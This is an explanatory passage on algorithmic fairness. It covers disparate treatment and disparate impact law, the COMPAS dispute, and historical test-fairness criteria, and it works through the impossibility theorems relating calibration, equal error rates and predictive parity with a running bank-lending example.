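A bank that knows applicants' groups has better ways to reach demographic parity. At present it approves 50 people in A and 25 in B and earns 15 units. It could lend to only 25 of the 50 high scorers in A, chosen at random, and its profit would fall to 10. Or it could keep all its present borrowers and add 25 low scorers from B, of whom only 5 would repay, and lose 40. Either way, some applicants in A and B with identical scores get different decisions because of their group. Demographic parity and blind treatment conflict here because the scores are distributed differently in the two groups.

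Methods that change the data instead of the decisions also need to know group membership. Feldman and colleagues' repair procedure replaces each person's value with the one at the same rank in a common distribution. In their invented example, a man with a test score of 500 and a woman with a score of 750 hold the same rank among people of their own sex, so the procedure gives both a score of 625. To do this, it must know each person's sex. It is harder to determine whether such repairs could make data safe for every possible use.

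An employer can remedy some disparities more simply, by dropping a requirement for everyone if it has nothing to do with the job. In 2021 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, won a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC at the time of the settlement, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and that many of the women had already done such work successfully.

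Dropping a test does not require treating any applicant differently because of sex, but finding out that it excludes women requires comparing women's and men's results. Such information may become scarcer in the United States, which would bring American officials a little closer to the position of French officials. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), the Trump administration wants to abolish a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of private employers report the demographic make-up of their workforces.

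### Disparate treatment against disparate impact

In American law, the ban on disparate treatment gives employers and lenders a reason to ignore group membership, but the ban on unjustified disparate impact gives them a reason to look at results by group. The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court stopped a power company from using intelligence tests and high school diplomas to select workers. Both requirements excluded many more black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the job. Congress reaffirmed the doctrine for employment in 1991.

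The two rules conflicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters an exam for promotion. About 60% of the white candidates passed (41 of 68), compared with 30% of the black and Hispanic candidates (15 of 50). The second rate is half the first, which is below the threshold of the 80% rule. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

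In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. The city had rejected the test results because of the race of the people who passed, and the majority held that it could do so only with strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. But the majority also allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Lipton and colleagues remark that training a model with group data and then making decisions without it fits this part of the ruling quite well, which makes the method's practical defects more awkward.

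Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, saw a deeper conflict. He wrote that the disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they often require employers to base decisions on racial outcomes. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so either.

The federal government now takes this view. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC has since submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The Education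 Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, also gave up such claims on August 7, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The FTC approved the change 2–0 and said it would still pursue disparate treatment in lending.

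The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that the only reliable way for a company to protect itself from disparate-impact claims is to balance its numbers by race, which is itself discrimination. Courts can already recognize when a neutral rule is a pretext for discrimination, so in the commission's view disparate-impact doctrine matters only where nobody has evidence of intent. Racial gaps can also have innocent causes outside the institution being sued.

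The FTC adds that almost any policy affects some groups differently. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification from a real case that had no disparate impact on any group. She had not had to pay at the time of writing.

Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact. An employer may keep a test that excludes more women than men if the test measures what the job requires and no less-discriminatory alternative exists. She also says the law protects people of every race and both sexes, so it does not favour some groups over others. She thinks automated hiring makes the doctrine more important, because software can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain, and a company that must justify its software has a reason to check that it works.

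Heriot's challenge is a good argument against treating every statistical gap as wrongful discrimination. If nearly every useful requirement has a disparate impact on someone, a system free of all such gaps is probably impossible. But the legal test also considers justification, and the challenge does not show how many requirements would fail that part. The FTC answers that the business necessity defence gives employers little protection in practice, so they act as if any gap were dangerous. New Haven did act this way, but one case cannot show how many other employers do, or how many improve their tests instead.

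The changes in enforcement have not abolished the disparate-impact doctrine. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, and leaves private and state-law claims in place. In one private case, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its hiring software. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

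### A proxy case before the Supreme Court

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, in which a parents' group argues that a Maryland school district used a race-neutral admissions policy to reduce the number of Asian American students at four selective middle schools. Students now enter a lottery if they do well enough on standardized tests, but those at more affluent schools need higher scores (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). Asian American students are concentrated in the affluent schools.

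The parents claim intentional discrimination by proxy, not that a disparate impact is unlawful in itself. The dispute is about whether they must show a disparate impact to prove intentional discrimination. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented among those admitted compared with their share of applicants. The parents object that, under this test, a government that never mentioned race could set and meet racial targets without any inquiry into its motives. The district calls its policy a "colorblind lottery".

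Everything depends on the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group makes up 40% of applicants, and that its share of places falls from 60% to 45% after a change of policy. The group is still overrepresented compared with its share of applicants, but it has lost a quarter of its places. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, says that evidence of a discriminatory motive should put the burden on the government to justify the policy, and fears that the lower court's approach would permit deliberate discrimination against many minorities. (Somin's wife was one of the lawyers for the challengers in an earlier, similar case in Virginia.)

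In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Supreme Court is considering whether a plaintiff must show that the targeted group "suffered an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". According to the docket, the parents' main brief is due on December 10, 2026, and the district's on January 19, 2027, with no date listed for argument. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect how disparate impact works in employment law.

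### Collecting group data to find bias

The European Union deals with part of the conflict by separating the data used to test a system from the data used to make decisions. Its data-protection law generally restricts the processing of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring.

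To use this permission, a provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit who can access the sensitive data, not pass it on to others, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission beyond high-risk systems.

A European bank could therefore use ethnic data to find out that its blind model approves far fewer people in group B, and which features are responsible. Anti-discrimination law still governs whether the bank may set a separate cut-off for each ethnic group, even if it has permission to process the data. Removing a feature that does not help predict repayment can narrow the gap while keeping the model blind. If the remaining gap comes from features that do predict repayment, the bank must accept it, give up some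 accuracy, or treat applicants differently by group.

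## Why can the main statistical criteria not all be met at once?

A bank can close almost any single gap between groups A and B by treating applicants differently by group, but closing one gap usually opens another. When the base rates differ, better data alone can prevent this only if it makes prediction perfect. The dispute over COMPAS made this conflict widely known.

### The dispute over COMPAS

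COMPAS, made by Northpointe, turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a risk score from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that started the dispute, reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts, treating scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk. A "positive" is a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive is a defendant who was labelled higher risk but was not arrested again in that period.

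| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (new arrest within two years) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Labelled higher risk | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| Share of the higher-risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled higher risk, while COMPAS labelled white reoffenders lower risk far more often than black reoffenders.

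Northpointe based its reply on the row above them. The label indicated roughly the same risk for both races, since 63% of the black defendants who had it reoffended and 59% of the white ones did. If anything, it slightly favoured black defendants. Chouldechova found that the scores were also approximately calibrated.

Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained when she raised the cut-off for "higher risk" to the level preferred by some critics, who had objected that ProPublica set it too low.

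Both sides were right about the numbers because they were answering different questions. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, says the judge asks how likely a person who gets the label is to reoffend, while the defendant asks how likely a person who will not reoffend is to get the label anyway. ProPublica made the same point in its response to Northpointe, writing that things look very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

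Suppose the higher-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. Chouldechova calculated that the average sentences of black and white defendants who would not reoffend would then differ by about 2.6 months, which is 12 months multiplied by the 0.214 difference in false positive rates.

ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but it does not explain the difference in error rates. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters kept too many reoffenders when processing the records, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorts the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, but it has little effect on the error rates because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

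### Test fairness in the 1960s and 1970s

Psychologists ran into the same conflict decades earlier. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, and people soon asked whether standardised tests broke the law. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the research that followed and find close parallels with modern work on algorithms.

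Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased against a group if it consistently predicted the group's later performance as too low or too high. This criterion is related to calibration. Cleary compared the SAT scores of black and white students at three integrated colleges with their grades, and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

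In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed a different criterion, that the number of people a test selects from each group should be proportional to the number in that group who would succeed. The bank does not meet this criterion, because it makes 50 loans in A, where 50 people would repay, but only 25 in B, where 35 would.

In the same year, Richard Darlington expressed these ideas and two others as correlations. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each criterion sets how strongly group membership may correlate with test scores. The last column applies to a case where actual success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores.

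| Criterion | Permitted correlation between group and test score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | group–success ÷ test–success | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | group–success | 0.2 |
| Darlington's third, related to equalized odds | group–success × test–success | 0.1 |
| Darlington's fourth, related to demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

No test can have all four of these correlations at once. If the test predicted success perfectly, the first three criteria would all require a correlation of 0.2, and if success had no correlation with group membership, all four would require 0. Computer scientists found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later. Thorndike's criterion lies between Cleary's and the third, but Darlington doubted that it would satisfy anyone, because experts on testing rarely settle a definition by compromise.

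In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed the criterion now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered equalized odds. They concluded that group parity criteria were not viable and could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They thought institutions should instead decide openly how much they valued reducing disadvantage, then choose the policy with the best expected results.

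Research on such definitions largely stopped after that. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Cole's later conclusion that the work had produced no generally accepted way to determine whether a test is fair. They hope computer scientists can avoid the same outcome by stating which values each criterion expresses.

### Calibration against equal average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for scores. They asked for three things:

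- calibration within groups
- the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted property (positives)
- the same average score in both groups for people who do not have it (negatives)

The second and third conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. If people who would repay get lower scores in B than in A, the system underestimates creditworthy people in B more than those in A.

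The proof starts from the fact that calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it. If 50 people in the group have a score of 0.8, calibration requires 40 of them to be positives, and their scores also add up to 50 × 0.8 = 40. The same is true at every other score, so the totals match for the whole group.

Let p be the group's base rate, x the average score among negatives and y the average score among positives. Dividing the sum of the scores by the number of people in the group gives

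(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

A perfect system would give every positive a score of 1 and every negative a score of 0. The left-hand side is the total score given to negatives, and the right-hand side is the total amount by which the positives' scores fall short of 1. Calibration makes these totals equal, so a system that scores positives too low must score negatives too high by the same total.

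In the lending example, the 50 people in A who would repay have an average score of 0.68. This is 0.32 below the maximum of 1, a total shortfall of 16 points. Because the scores are calibrated, each group's scores add up to the number of people who would repay, so the 50 people in A who would default have 16 points in total, an average of 0.32. The 35 people in B who would repay have an average score of only 0.54. Their total shortfall is also about 16 points, but it is spread over 65 people who would default, who average about 0.25. Creditworthy people score 0.14 less on average in B than in A, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

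Now suppose that x and y were the same in both groups. The base rates are 0.5 and 0.35, so

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.65x + 0.35y = 0.35

The first equation gives x = 1 − y. Substituting this into the second gives 0.65 − 0.3y = 0.35, so y = 1 and x = 0. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, everyone who would repay must score exactly 1 and everyone else exactly 0. Any two different base rates lead to the same result. In each group, x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y), where p is the group's base rate. Because p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, both equations can hold only if 1 − y is zero.

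Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the system already knows the true share of positives among people with each set of features, so their theorem doesn't depend on a poor algorithm or too few past cases. It also covers systems that assign scores partly at random and systems that know everyone's group. They proved an approximate version too, which matters for whether near-equality is easier to achieve.

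### Predictive parity against equal error rates

Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions and follows from counting the people in each cell of a table like the bank's. Suppose a group has N people, a base rate p, a false positive rate FPR and a false negative rate FNR. Its positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people classified positive who are positive, so predictive parity means equal PPV across groups.

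true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

false positives = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Among people classified positive, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line by the first, setting the result equal to this ratio and solving for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is not, FPR has to differ, unless it is zero in both.

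The bank's PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is 0.25. In A, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the bank approves 80% of those who would repay, so

FPR = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%

In B, p/(1 − p) is 35/65, or 0.54, and the bank approves 57% of those who would repay (20 of 35), so

FPR = 0.54 × 0.25 × 0.57 = 7.7%

Creditworthy applicants in B can complain that the bank approves only 57% of them, compared with 80% in A. But the bank approves uncreditworthy applicants less often in B than in A.

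If B had A's error rates instead, the bank would approve 28 of the 35 people who would repay and 13 of the 65 who would not. Of the 41 people approved, 68% would repay, compared with 80% in A, so equalising the error rates would break predictive parity.

The bank's current scores aren't informative enough to achieve those rates in B. The bank could equalise the error rates at a different level by choosing some borrowers by lottery. It would lend to 76% of people who score 0.8 in A, and to everyone who scores 0.8 and 8% of those who score 0.2 in B. In both groups, it would approve about 61% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would not. The repayment rates among borrowers would again be 80% in A and 68% in B, and the bank would lose about 1 unit instead of making a profit of 15.

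The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. If its error rates for white defendants had matched those for black defendants, only 51% of the white defendants labelled higher risk would have reoffended, compared with 63% of the black defendants given that label.

But the theorem explains only part of the gap that ProPublica found. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders was 1.63 times as high among black defendants as among white ones. With equal PPV and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. It was actually 1.91 times as high, mostly because COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders, compared with 52% of white ones.

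The identity also doesn't determine which group must have which errors. COMPAS could have had equal PPV and equal false positive rates if it had missed a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones. *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance*, a paper on psychological testing, helps explain the pattern that occurred. It considers a test that measures one trait in the same way in two groups with different averages but the same amount of variation. The group with the higher average will have a higher true positive rate and a higher PPV, but also a higher false positive rate. COMPAS fits this pattern on all three measures. This doesn't establish that it measured risk equally well for both races, since the pattern could have other causes.

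### Which criteria conflict

*Classification* proves similar results for other pairs of criteria. Some of these results need a stricter form of predictive parity, in which the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid must also be the same in each group. In the table, the base rates differ, and each group contains both people who would repay and people who would not.

| Pair of criteria | Both can hold only if | Does perfect prediction satisfy both? |
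|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups; equal average scores among positives and among negatives | prediction is perfect | Yes |
| Equalized odds; predictive parity | there are no false positives, or no true positives | Yes |
| Equalized odds; strict predictive parity | every prediction is right, or every prediction is wrong | Yes |
| Demographic parity; equalized odds | approval is unrelated to repayment | No |
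| Demographic parity; strict predictive parity | never | No |
| Calibration within groups; equal average scores for whole groups | never | No |

The fourth row covers constant rules and lotteries. A group's approval rate is

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR is the true positive rate, the share of people who would repay whom the bank approves. If both rates are the same in each group but p differs, the approval rates can match only if TPR equals FPR. The bank is then just as likely to approve someone who will default as someone who will repay.

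The last two rows have no exceptions. When scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same average score. If two groups have the same approval rate, and approved applicants would repay at the same rate in both groups, as would rejected applicants, then the groups must have the same base rate.

Weaker pairs of criteria are often compatible. The bank could satisfy both demographic parity and ordinary predictive parity by lending to 25 high scorers in each group, 80% of whom would repay. It could also combine predictive parity with equal opportunity by lending to all the high scorers in B and a randomly chosen 71% of those in A. In each group, it would then approve 57% of the people who would repay, and 80% of its borrowers would still repay. Its profit would fall only from 15 to 12. The false positive rates would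 remain unequal, at 14% in A and 8% in B, and 14 high scorers in A would lose their loans.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to test the scores for one criterion and the decisions for another. Suppose the bank had better information about B and could give a score of 0.68 to 41 people, of whom 28 would repay, and a score of 0.12 to the other 59, of whom 7 would. These scores are calibrated apart from rounding. With a cut-off of 0.5 in both groups, the bank's decisions would also satisfy equalized odds, because its error rates in B would match those in A. The decisions would not satisfy predictive parity, and the scores would not meet Kleinberg and colleagues' requirement of equal average scores among negatives. The claim that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible therefore needs to specify whether the error rates are those of the scores or of the decisions.

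Miconi adds Thorndike's proportional criterion to the conflict. The number of people a system classifies as positive, divided by the number who really are positive, equals

TPR + FPR × (1 − p)/p

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates, and the false positive rate is above zero, the ratio of people labelled higher risk to people who reoffend still depends on the group's reoffending rate. COMPAS labelled 59% of black defendants higher risk, and 51% of black defendants reoffended. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. By this measure, COMPAS was harsher on black defendants, even though those it labelled higher risk reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label.

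### Why the exceptions are called trivial

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem shows that a system can satisfy all three of their conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features reveal each person's outcome with certainty. Researchers often call these cases trivial because each has an obvious solution. The system can give everyone the same score when base rates are equal, and it can predict every outcome correctly when it has perfect information, so neither group has any errors.

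Future outcomes can rarely be predicted perfectly, because people with identical records often behave differently. COMPAS's predictions were far from perfect, since only 61% of the defendants it labelled higher risk reoffended.

The word "trivial" fits equal base rates less well. If B had the same numbers as A in the lending example, the bank's rule would satisfy all four main criteria while getting 20% of its decisions wrong. It would be useful but imperfect, with no disparity between the groups. So the claim that only useless or infallible systems can meet these criteria is true only if base rates differ.

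Even when base rates are equal, an informative system may not meet all the criteria. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in each group would repay, but the bank has no useful records about B and gives everyone in that group a score of 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but people who would repay have an average score of 0.68 in A and 0.5 in B. The bank could equalise the scores by ignoring what it knows about A, or it could look for better information about B.

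### When the decision-maker knows the group

A bank could try to avoid the conflict by giving up predictive parity and requiring only equalized odds. Morgan and Pass (2018), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, argue that the problem then arises for whoever uses the system. They imagine a decision-maker who sees the classifier's output and the group of the person being classified, and who wants the best results by some measure that depends only on the decision and that person's true outcome.

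They call a classifier's treatment fair if it satisfies a version of equalized odds. Their second requirement, "rational fairness", is that a decision-maker, whatever their goals, can ignore group membership without getting worse results. They prove that when there are two possible outcomes, both requirements can hold only in contexts they call trivial, where the base rates are nearly equal or the features distinguish the two outcomes perfectly.

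Suppose the bank's computer uses lotteries to equalise the error rates and shows a loan officer only "approve" or "refuse". The officer also knows each applicant's group, and that 80% of the recommended applicants in A would repay but only 68% of those in B. A loan is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above 75%, so the officer can make more money by accepting the computer's recommendations in A and rejecting everyone in B. An officer who always followed the computer would keep the error rates equal, but would knowingly lose money on the loans in B.

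Morgan and Pass say that a rational decision-maker is "forced" to discriminate in such cases, but that is true only if the decision-maker cares about nothing except the results in their model. The officer might refuse on principle to consider group membership, the bank might hide it from the officer, or a law might punish its use. These measures can work, but they have to overcome the incentive to discriminate that the classifier's equal error rates created. Making the recommendations equally reliable in both groups would remove this incentive but bring back unequal error rates.

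Their theorem also covers classifications with more than two outcomes, where a partial solution is possible. Suppose a bank distinguishes between early repayment, late repayment and default, and can identify future defaulters with certainty. If the same share of repayers in both groups repay early, the bank can satisfy both requirements by predicting only whether each borrower will repay or default, without predicting who will repay early.

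### When one criterion is enough to rule out a useful system

Most of these results show that one criterion conflicts with another, but a single criterion can also be too demanding. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) shows that in some populations, no system that satisfies equal opportunity can be more accurate than a constant classifier, even if the system knows everyone's group and may use lotteries.

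In one of their examples, rescaled to 160 loan applicants, the bank knows only each applicant's group, C or D, and whether the applicant has savings.

| | C, no savings | C, savings | D, no savings | D, savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Would repay | 27 | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Repayment rate | 45% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

Approving everyone would be right in 104 of 160 cases, or 65%. The most accurate rule refuses only the people in C without savings, most of whom would default. It is right in 110 cases, or 69%. But it approves only 15 of the 42 people in C who would repay and all 62 in D, so it badly violates equal opportunity.

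A compromise would be less accurate than approving everyone. For every ten people in C without savings whom the bank refuses, it gains one correct decision on average, because 5.5 of them would default and 4.5 would repay. To keep approval rates equal between C and D among people who would repay, it must then refuse about nine people in D, even if it chooses them from those without savings. Most of them would repay, so these refusals reduce the number of correct decisions by more than four. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity is therefore to approve everyone.

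Equal opportunity can be incompatible with beating a constant classifier only when the features leave some uncertainty about the outcome. If the features determined the outcome completely, a perfect classifier would satisfy equal opportunity. Pinzón and colleagues proved that populations with this conflict exist whenever the permitted features can take at least two values, but not that they are common. They also gave a condition that guarantees a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and still beat a constant one.

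In the original lending example, this problem arises under equalized odds if the bank aims for profit, but not under equal opportunity, which reduces profit only from 15 to 12. In A, the bank's scores let it approve those who would repay at no more than four times the rate of those who would default. Equalized odds requires the same approval rates in B, so this limit applies to all 200 applicants. If the bank approves 1% of the 115 who would default, it loses 3.45 units, and it can earn at most 3.40 by approving 4% of the 85 who would repay. Every rule that satisfies equalized odds and makes any loans therefore loses money, so the bank does best by refusing everyone.

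Researchers are still extending these results. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) expresses many group criteria as comparisons of the average loss that a system's decisions cause each group. It examines how limits on fairness arise from the data, the learning algorithm and the set of rules the algorithm can choose from.

### Human judges

These proofs apply to human decisions as well as to algorithms. Chouldechova's identity uses only the number of people in each cell of a table, so it holds regardless of who or what sorted them. Suppose a judge detains some defendants and releases others, and two groups would reoffend at different rates. If the detained defendants in both groups would have reoffended equally often, then the share of defendants detained among those who would not have reoffended, or the share released among those who would, must differ between the groups. The only exceptions are when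 every detained defendant would have reoffended or none would.

The conflict would therefore remain even if courts stopped using COMPAS. It might be harder to notice, because judges don't normally write down a numerical risk for each defendant, and without those numbers nobody can check calibration.

Miconi warns against using the theorems to excuse every disparity. Some gap is unavoidable when base rates differ, but a particular gap may still come from prejudice, poor records or a badly chosen cut-off. If a judge detains black defendants and releases white ones with the same records and risk of reoffending, none of these theorems makes that difference unavoidable.

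## How much of the conflict remains when near-equality is enough?

Bank auditors don't expect error rates in two groups to match exactly. Group B in the lending example has only 35 creditworthy applicants, and in a sample of that size chance alone typically moves an approval rate by about eight percentage points. The American 80% rule also allows a gap. One reply to the impossibility theorems is therefore that they rule out exact equality, which people never wanted, and that a useful system could still come close enough on every main criterion.

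### How near is near?

Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this reply with a second theorem. Suppose that calibration holds, and that the groups have equal average scores among positives and among negatives, all to within a small relative error ε. Then either the groups' base rates must be nearly equal or prediction must be nearly perfect, to within an amount f(ε) that shrinks to zero as ε does.

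The theorem gives no practical size for f(ε). If f(0.05) were 0.01, a tolerance of 5% would hardly help anyone. If it were 0.3, the bank's base rates of 0.5 and 0.35 would count as nearly equal, and the theorem would not restrict the bank.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derived a formula that fills this gap. For calibrated scores it reads

(p_A − p_B) × (u + v) = p_B × d₁ + (1 − p_B) × d₀

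Here p_A and p_B are the base rates, u is 1 minus the average score of people in A who would repay, and v is the average score of people in A who would default. The right-hand side combines the two disparities. The difference between A's and B's average scores is d₁ among people who would repay and d₀ among people who would default.

At the bank, u and v are both 0.32, so the left-hand side is 0.15 × 0.64 = 0.096. The disparities are 0.137 and 0.074, and their weighted average is also 0.096. To keep both disparities to at most 0.05, the bank would need u + v to be at most 0.05/0.15, or one third. Creditworthy people in A would then have to score at least 0.83 on average, compared with 0.68 now. The bank would need much better information than it has to achieve this, though its predictions could still be well short of perfect. With its current accuracy in A, it could meet the tolerance only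 if the base rates differed by less than about eight percentage points.

The conflict shrinks gradually as base rates converge or predictions improve. COMPAS was far from near-equality, since its false positive and false negative rates each differed by about 20 percentage points between black and white defendants.

### What five points would permit at the bank

The same tolerance can apply to the bank's decisions. Suppose that the approval rate among people who would repay, the approval rate among people who would not, and the share of borrowers who repay may each differ by up to five percentage points between A and B. The bank can stay within these limits using its existing scores by lending to a random 30 of the 50 high scorers in A and a random 23 of the 25 in B. The rates under this rule are averages over many draws.

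| | Present rule (A and B) | Rule within five points (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 50 and 25 | 30 and 23 |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% and 57% | 48% and 53% |
| Approval rate among those who would not repay | 20% and 8% | 12% and 7% |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 10 and 15 | 26 and 17 |
| Bank's total profit | 15 | 10.6 |

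The tolerance matters because no rule that lends to both groups could equalise all three rates exactly with these scores. But nobody in B gains anything, because the bank closes the gaps almost entirely by turning away good applicants in A, and it also turns away two high scorers in B. The bank must also use group membership, since a high scorer has a 60% chance of a loan in A and a 92% chance in B. Approval rates of 30% and 23% still fall slightly short of the 80% rule.

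The bank can't raise B to A's present level with these scores. To approve 75% of creditworthy people in B, it would have to lend to every high scorer there and about 42% of the low scorers, and it would then approve 46% of the people in B who would default. Better records about B could help, but they would have to make the bank's decisions more accurate in B than they are in A. If the bank kept its decisions in A unchanged, it could satisfy all three tolerances only by approving at least 84% of creditworthy people in B and about 15% of those who would default.

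Changing the shared cut-off doesn't usually solve the problem either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with two simulated groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. The information about people is equally good in both groups, and the scores are calibrated. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives.

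### Testing near-equality on real data

The most optimistic evidence comes from Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They argued that practitioners are usually content with approximate fairness, and that systems are then abundant that satisfy three supposedly incompatible criteria: equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity.

They first had a computer count the combinations of whole-percentage rates that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. When the base rates were 40% and 50%, it found none with exact equality, 106 with a tolerance of two percentage points and 1,116 with a tolerance of five. Base rates near 50% allowed more combinations than extreme ones. This makes sense because the identity depends on the ratio of positives to negatives, which is 1.5 times as high at a base rate of 50% as at 40%, but 2.25 times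 as high at 20% as at 10%.

Many of these combinations would be useless in practice. In at least 495 of the 1,116, fewer than half of the people selected in either group are really positive, so selecting people at random would do better in the group with a base rate of 50%.

Bell and colleagues then examined five real data sets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' grades, Taiwanese loans, diabetes symptoms in Bangladesh, and American census data on matters such as employment and travel time. For each task, they asked whether any selection of a given size could satisfy all three criteria to within a small margin, without lowering the share of correct selections. They required 30% of selections to be wrong, so that perfect prediction could not solve the problem. Of 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected characteristic, all but three had a selection of at least one size that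 worked.

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Sizes of selection that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan, by sex | 21% and 24% | all |
| Travel time in New York, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% of people |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh, by sex | 45% and 90% | 5% to 10% of people |
| German exam in Ukraine, urban and rural | 9% and 27% | none |

These results are weaker than they seem because the computer used the true outcomes to choose its selections, so it could place the errors wherever they balanced the groups. A bank doesn't know who will default, and its records may not let it find such a selection. Bell and colleagues justified the procedure by noting that a model able to make the selection must exist, since a function could look up each person by number. They left open how to find a feasible model from the features, and whether one is easier to find when many exist.

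Selecting only a few people also makes near-equality too easy to achieve. If a clinic selects 10% of the diabetes patients and at most 70% of those are correct, it finds no more than about 11% of the people who have the disease. The false negative rates are then close to 100% for both men and women, so they can hardly differ. Bell and colleagues present scarce resources as an advantage because a shorter list is usually more accurate, but part of the advantage comes from leaving out almost everyone in both groups.

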